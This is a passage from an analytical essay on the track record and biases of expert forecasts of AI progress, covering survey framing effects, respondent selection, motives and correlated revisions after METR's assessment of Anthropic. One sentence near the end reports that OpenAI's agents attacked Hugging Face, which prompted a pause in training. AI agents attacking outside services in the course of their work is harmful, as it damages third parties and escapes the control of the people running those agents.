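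*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules for a stricter contest, still pending, in which Kurzweil bets that a machine will pass by 2029 and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bets that it won't. In October 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a probability of 85% in response to Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. They also expected an AI to pass an hour-long test with informed, hostile judges in May 2029. If they are right, an AI will pass even that test about eleven years before the AGI-09 median.

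An early arrival is only weak evidence that the respondents judged badly. Their medians gave a 10% chance by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040, which implies roughly 20% by 2025. Nine of the 21 also gave ten to twenty years as their best guess, a period that includes 2025.

AI Impacts describes the schoolwork milestone as passing an online third-grade test. By 2023, ChatGPT could write a passable high school history essay, which is harder than a written exam for eight-year-olds. The respondent who warned that better language processing might be enough to pass such an exam seems to have been right. A chatbot that can pass one still can't do many things an eight-year-old can, such as finding a lost shoe or learning a playground game by watching it.

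Forecasts about research-level science are the hardest to score. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But people chose that problem and built a specialised program to solve it, so the prize went to scientists with a powerful tool. The proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI reported in 2026 is a stronger example of AI doing research, because an AI system generated it. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but if the proof holds, few would deny that it is work of that rank. A strict judge could still ask for discoveries in an experimental science, where reasoning alone can't settle a question.

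On a generous reading, AI produced Nobel-quality work 19 years earlier than forecast, and before any machine had passed an hour-long Turing test. That would vindicate the respondents who thought science might be easier for a machine than conversation. Forecasts for two of the four milestones, superhuman AI and the hour-long test, could not yet be scored because neither would have been reached.

### Did money matter?

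Most AGI-09 respondents thought that even $100 billion a year would bring the milestones forward by only a few years. Technology companies have since spent on that scale, mostly on chips and data centres, and the systems that have reached some of the milestones were trained with that equipment.

The respondents were partly right to stress breakthroughs by a few capable people. A team of eight at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. But the respondents seem to have missed how much such an idea would gain from more computing power. None of the doubts reported in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* concerns whether faster or more numerous computers would help. Moravec's view that programs improve when researchers get better machines has proved more accurate here than McCarthy's view that the machines were already good enough.

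Their warning against putting all the money into a single approach also looks wrong so far. Companies concentrated on large neural networks, which produced the systems that passed the short Turing test.

This is still a loose test, because nobody can know how AI would have progressed since 2009 without the spending, and the money partly followed success instead of causing it. The respondents were also asked about funding for AGI research, which many probably pictured as grants and salaries. Their error still matters for today's forecasts. If spending on computing accounts for much of the recent progress, a forecast that assumes steady progress also assumes that this spending will keep growing.

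### Task milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked about 32 specific tasks as well as human-level AI, and many of the forecast dates have since passed. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander graded those forecasts in 2023 and compared them with the answers from 2022, when AI Impacts asked a mostly new group the same questions.

| Task | 50% year given in 2016 | 50% year given in 2022 | Achieved, by Alexander's grading |
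|---|---|---|---|
| Playing poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Writing simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answering questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explaining its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Writing a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beating the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
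| Folding laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 group's forecasts looked very accurate. By Alexander's count, six milestones came earlier than the group predicted and six came later. The early ones mostly involved language and code, while the late ones included video games and laundry. Only one milestone fell outside the group's 90% confidence range.

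The 2022 group did far worse. Nine milestones came earlier than it expected and none came later. The group had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. AI had already achieved some of these milestones when the researchers answered, which may have confused them. But ChatGPT achieved five more about three months after the survey closed, and the group had expected those to take between four and ten years.

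Alexander suspects that both groups guessed by how hard a task sounded, placing easy tasks about three years away, middling ones five to ten and hard ones about fifty, whatever the year. The typical forecast date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. It would have moved six years if forecasters had kept the same distances, and not at all if they had kept the same dates. For a history essay, a guess of "about seven years" happened to be right in 2016 but was badly wrong in 2022. If Alexander is correct, the first group's good score was largely luck and gives little reason to trust its forecast of 2061 for human-level AI.

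The grades are less certain than the counts suggest. Alexander's table for 2016 lists transcribing speech at human level and building a 3D model from video as achieved, but his table for 2022 does not. Without those two, only four milestones came early. Commenters on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a separate grading that also found the 2016 group well calibrated, disputed the transcription result too. One reported that a member of AI Impacts would have graded both the sorting of long lists and the Python programs as failures, because the questions specified the kind of neural network and how it had to do the tasks.

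The largest error may be one that has emerged in mathematics since 2023. The 2016 group's latest date for any of the 32 tasks was 2066, for producing theorems that a top journal would publish. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, AI has produced at least one such theorem 40 years before that date. One proof doesn't show that AI can do this routinely, but it makes it hard to believe that the forecast was 40 years too early.

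### Forecasts with faster feedback

The Forecasting Research Institute recruits a more select group, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The Institute found that its median expert was also underestimating progress on benchmarks. In one case, the median expert forecast a score of 14% and AI systems reached 33%. The comparison is fair only if both figures refer to the same problems, because scores can change without any change in the AI when the makers of a test correct or replace some of its questions.

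An error of this kind would lead an expert to expect automated AI research to arrive later than it will, as long as the benchmark measures skills that such research needs. The size of the error can't be converted into a number of years, because a model can double its score on a set of hard problems and still be unable to choose a research project.

Most questions on Metaculus resolve within months, so forecasters get repeated feedback that they don't get when predicting the date of human-level AI. Metaculus reports that its combined forecasts on AI clearly beat simple rules of thumb. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, in which the site's advantage over one such rule was about 30% smaller for AI than for all subjects together. The site's questions about general AI are the most relevant to predicting an intelligence explosion, but they are still open,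 so they aren't part of this record.

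## What distorts experts' dates?

A forecast date depends on more than the forecaster's beliefs about AI. The year by which forecasters give human-level AI a 50% chance has shifted by 17 years with the form of the question and by 22 years with the group asked. Money and reputation may also influence dates, though nobody seems to have measured how much. When many forecasters change their dates at once, as they did in November 2026, they may all be relying on the same evidence.

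### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asks others the same about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, or hardly later, but in every round of the survey it has been more than fifty years later.

| Round | 50% year for every task | 50% year for every occupation | Gap |
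|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gives it as 122 years away.

In 2023, the researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047. They gave full automation of occupations a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, which implies roughly 15% to 20% by 2047. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

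Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but suggest several possibilities. One is that AI Impacts told only the researchers forecasting dates for tasks to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could explain the whole gap only if researchers thought a disruption was more likely than not. If machines had a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2047 without a disruption and no chance with one, the probability of a disruption would have to be 60% to bring the overall chance down to 20%.

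Another possibility is that thinking about particular jobs makes full automation seem further off. Before estimating when full automation would happen, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last. Toby Walsh's survey, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), provides weak evidence against this. His participants also classified a long list of occupations before dating human-level AI, yet the AI experts' 50% year was 2061, the same as in the 2016 AI Impacts round when the question was about tasks.

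Respondents may also have pictured companies replacing their workers, which takes longer than building machines that could do the work. The news site ViveUSA gave a similar explanation for the gap in 2026, writing that jobs would not necessarily disappear at once. But AI Impacts had told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption", so this explanation holds only if many respondents ignored the instruction.

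A real change in the question's meaning, by contrast, can leave the date almost unchanged. For the 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defined human-level AI as machines that outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That is a much lower standard than outperforming everyone at every task, but the year by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance was still about 2060, as in the AI Impacts rounds of 2016 and 2022. Respondents seem to react more to the general idea of human-level AI than to the exact definition.

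### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also tests how the form of the question affects the answers, by asking half of the respondents for years and the other half for probabilities after 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the combined forecast reached 50% in about 2040 (17 years away) for the first group and about 2057 (34 years away) for the second.

Respondents may treat the periods on the form as a scale, though this is only a guess. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years might give a low, a middling and a fairly high probability without thinking hard about any of them, which would put the 50% year between 20 and 40 years away.

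*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) criticised the 2016 round for reporting this effect without a statistical test, and noted that it was unclear which form was more accurate. That is still unknown, but the effect has since appeared in two more rounds, so it is probably real. AI Impacts gives the two forms equal weight, so the widely quoted 2047 combines the answers of two groups that differed by 17 years. That gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between 2022 and 2023.

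The change in forecast dates between survey rounds is more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost constant. Even the later of the two 2023 answers was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast.

Grace and colleagues cite a far larger effect from a study of a different question, the size of existential risks from AI. College graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them the odds of some other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to working with numbers, which may protect them from errors on that scale.

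### Who gives the answers

Walsh's survey also shows how much the date depends on who is asked. He asked AI experts and non-experts the same question, and the non-experts' 50% year was 22 years earlier. He recruited the non-experts through an online article about an AI system that had beaten the world's top poker players. These readers were probably more interested in AI than most people, and they had just read about one of its successes.

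Forecasts also differ within the profession. In the 2023 AI Impacts round, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest did. Surveys at a conference in Beijing and one in Boston could therefore produce noticeably different dates even if the participants were equally expert.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose researchers' dates are spread evenly from 2030 to 2130, so the true median is 2080. If 23% of those with dates before 2060 reply but only 11.5% of the others do, the overall response rate is 15%, as it was in 2023, and the median among the replies is 2065. The result would be 15 years too early, and the survey team couldn't tell from the response rate.

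AI Impacts tried to prevent a skewed response by describing the survey vaguely in its invitations and paying people to take part. It checked some questions for signs of skew and found no large effect. It also found that the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences held very similar views to the whole sample, so the added conferences and journals probably didn't cause the 13-year jump.

AI companies and conferences on general AI, like the one in 2009, select more strongly for people who believe in general AI. AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect people who work on general AI to be too optimistic. Those who think it is feasible soon are more likely to take up the work, and people usually underestimate how long their own projects will take.

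Some evidence suggests that these people also know the most. In 2023, published AI researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open mathematical problem by 2050. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds, it took three years. Anthropic expected much faster progress than the researchers did. In March 2025, it told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, as quoted in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that was sceptical of the forecast. Models have since become superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That is closer to Anthropic's forecast than to the researchers', though still well short of most disciplines.

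Insiders' knowledge mostly covers the present and the next few months. For example, Anthropic finished training one of its unreleased models in July 2026, and the public still couldn't use it in November. Infobae reports that including such models raised the estimated speedup in the company's progress from 1.7 times to 1.9 times. This knowledge gives insiders a real advantage in predicting 2027, but it helps much less in judging whether progress will continue once the easy ideas run out, and it can't by itself explain why forecasts differ by decades.

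### Money, reputation and what a motive shows

A near date can help a company raise money. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the leading AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to manage investors' expectations. The founder was explaining why companies would release their best models, but the same pressure could affect what companies say about the future. University researchers face the opposite pressure, because colleagues may laugh at early dates. Even a company researcher who defended the word "singularity" in the interviews began with "though it is mocked".

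Neither pressure's effect on forecasts has been measured. Company researchers expect faster progress than academics do, but that could also be because they have better information or because people who expect fast progress are more likely to join. Comparing the same people's dates before and after they changed employers would help separate these causes. Kokotajlo still gives some of the earliest dates after leaving OpenAI, so a salary there can't explain his current view. But people who leave because they are alarmed aren't typical employees, so his case doesn't show how a salary affects most employees' forecasts.

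In the clearest check on a company's public statements, METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated the acceleration rather than exaggerated it, though the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* dates the share listing to 19 November, two weeks after METR published its findings.

Anthropic also had reasons to understate its progress. Rodriguez explains that the company had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. The August report stated that Anthropic's models hadn't reached that point. Companies may also want to keep technical details from competitors. The same company can therefore have motives to overstate its progress to investors and understate it to regulators and rivals, so outsiders can't tell from motives alone whether a particular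 statement is too optimistic or too modest.

METR's independence matters for the same reason. It takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free access to their models and needs their permission to investigate. During the Anthropic assessment, the company offered one co-author a job, which they declined. According to Mother Jones, METR has since changed its rules so that anyone who receives such an offer must withdraw. No METR employee owned Anthropic shares at the time, though some have close friends at AI companies.

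A motive to give an early date doesn't show that the true date is late. If a founder would say "2028" whatever the evidence, hearing it shouldn't make a listener's estimate earlier or later. The same is true of an academic who would say "not this century" to avoid ridicule. In both cases, it makes more sense to ignore the date and look at the evidence behind it.

### One report behind many revisions

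Ten forecasts that agree are strong evidence only if their errors are largely independent. If the errors are equally large and every pair has the same correlation ρ (rho), the average of n forecasts is as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between forecasts (ρ) is 0.5, ten forecasts count as only 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand would count as slightly less than two.

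The experts' revisions of November 2026 were highly correlated. According to Mowshowitz, the AI Futures Project named METR's report on Anthropic as "the single biggest source" when it moved its dates to 2027. He presents Christiano's new predictions as another reaction to the report, and Rodriguez describes experts who changed their minds because of it. The experts are also in close contact. Mother Jones calls the organisations concerned with AI risks "a small world", and mentions that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

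These experts were right to respond to important new evidence, and they interpreted it in different ways. But their agreement doesn't confirm the evidence. If Anthropic's test scores exaggerate its progress, or METR misjudged the evidence Anthropic redacted, most of the revised dates are too early for the same reason.

The forecasters had shared a source before, METR's measurements of task length. The AI Futures Project's earlier model, Chan and colleagues' mid-2028 date and the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, which suggests a median of three years to AGI, all rely on those measurements. Forecasters also use one another as reference points. A commenter on Kokotajlo and colleagues' April update placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at the numbers again and found that this was wrong.

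Forecasters have moved their dates together, both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December 2025, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Around then, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said many people had done the same over the past year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was, according to HotNews.ro. Less than a year after that, many forecasters were moving their dates earlier.

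Evidence from another company is a better test of METR's finding. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published later in November, reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. But overall progress in OpenAI's models had sped up much less than in Anthropic's. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's version of the Epoch index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, while METR found that Anthropic's pace had almost doubled.

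OpenAI's result weakens the case for applying Anthropic's acceleration to the whole industry. A forecaster who had relied on both companies' data would have had reason to revise by less. The result doesn't show that METR was wrong about Anthropic, because the periods and the versions of the index differ.

Sceptics can share evidence too. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than METR's tests suggest. It uses little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. If several sceptics cite the same OpenAI figures, their agreement should also count for less.

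### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about AI can help to bring itself about by influencing the people who build AI. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. In September 2026 it announced that it had succeeded, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports. OpenAI had chosen the date, directed its work towards it and judged the result. Meeting the date is therefore better evidence of its ability to carry out a plan than of its skill at forecasting.

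A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues used their 2027 date to argue that a pause had become extremely urgent. If companies or governments act on that argument, the date will pass without an intelligence explosion partly because people believed the forecast.

Events in 2026 made a deliberate slowdown a practical possibility. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September and later set out what he wanted from AI legislation in a second essay. No clear slowdown has followed so far, since Anthropic's pace in October was still about twice its earlier rate.

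If a real slowdown comes, a missed date will reveal much less about the forecaster. Suppose a reader is undecided between two models of AI progress and gives each a 50% chance of being right:

| | Fast model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an explosion by 2030 with no slowdown | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of an explosion by 2030 with a slowdown | 20% | 5% |

If 2030 passes without an explosion, the probability that the fast model is right falls from 50% to 18% if there was no slowdown, but only to 46% if there was one.

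The condition could also excuse almost any failed forecast, because Lifland and colleagues exclude a "substantial deliberate slowdown" without saying how large a slowdown counts. A threshold set in advance would prevent this. As one way to monitor the pace of progress, OpenAI has proposed tracking its base models' perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text. If such a measure kept improving at the old rate, a few announced pauses would not excuse a missed date.

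### What to ask about a date

Five questions cover most of what a reader needs to know about a dated forecast:

- What exactly has to happen, and would someone who doubts the forecast agree that it had?
- How likely does the forecaster think it is by that year, and by which years do they see a 10% and a 90% chance?
- What does the forecast assume about spending, regulation and deliberate pauses, and how large a change would break the assumption?
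- How did the forecaster reach the date, and which other forecasts rely on the same data?
- What did the forecaster predict before, and what made them change their mind?
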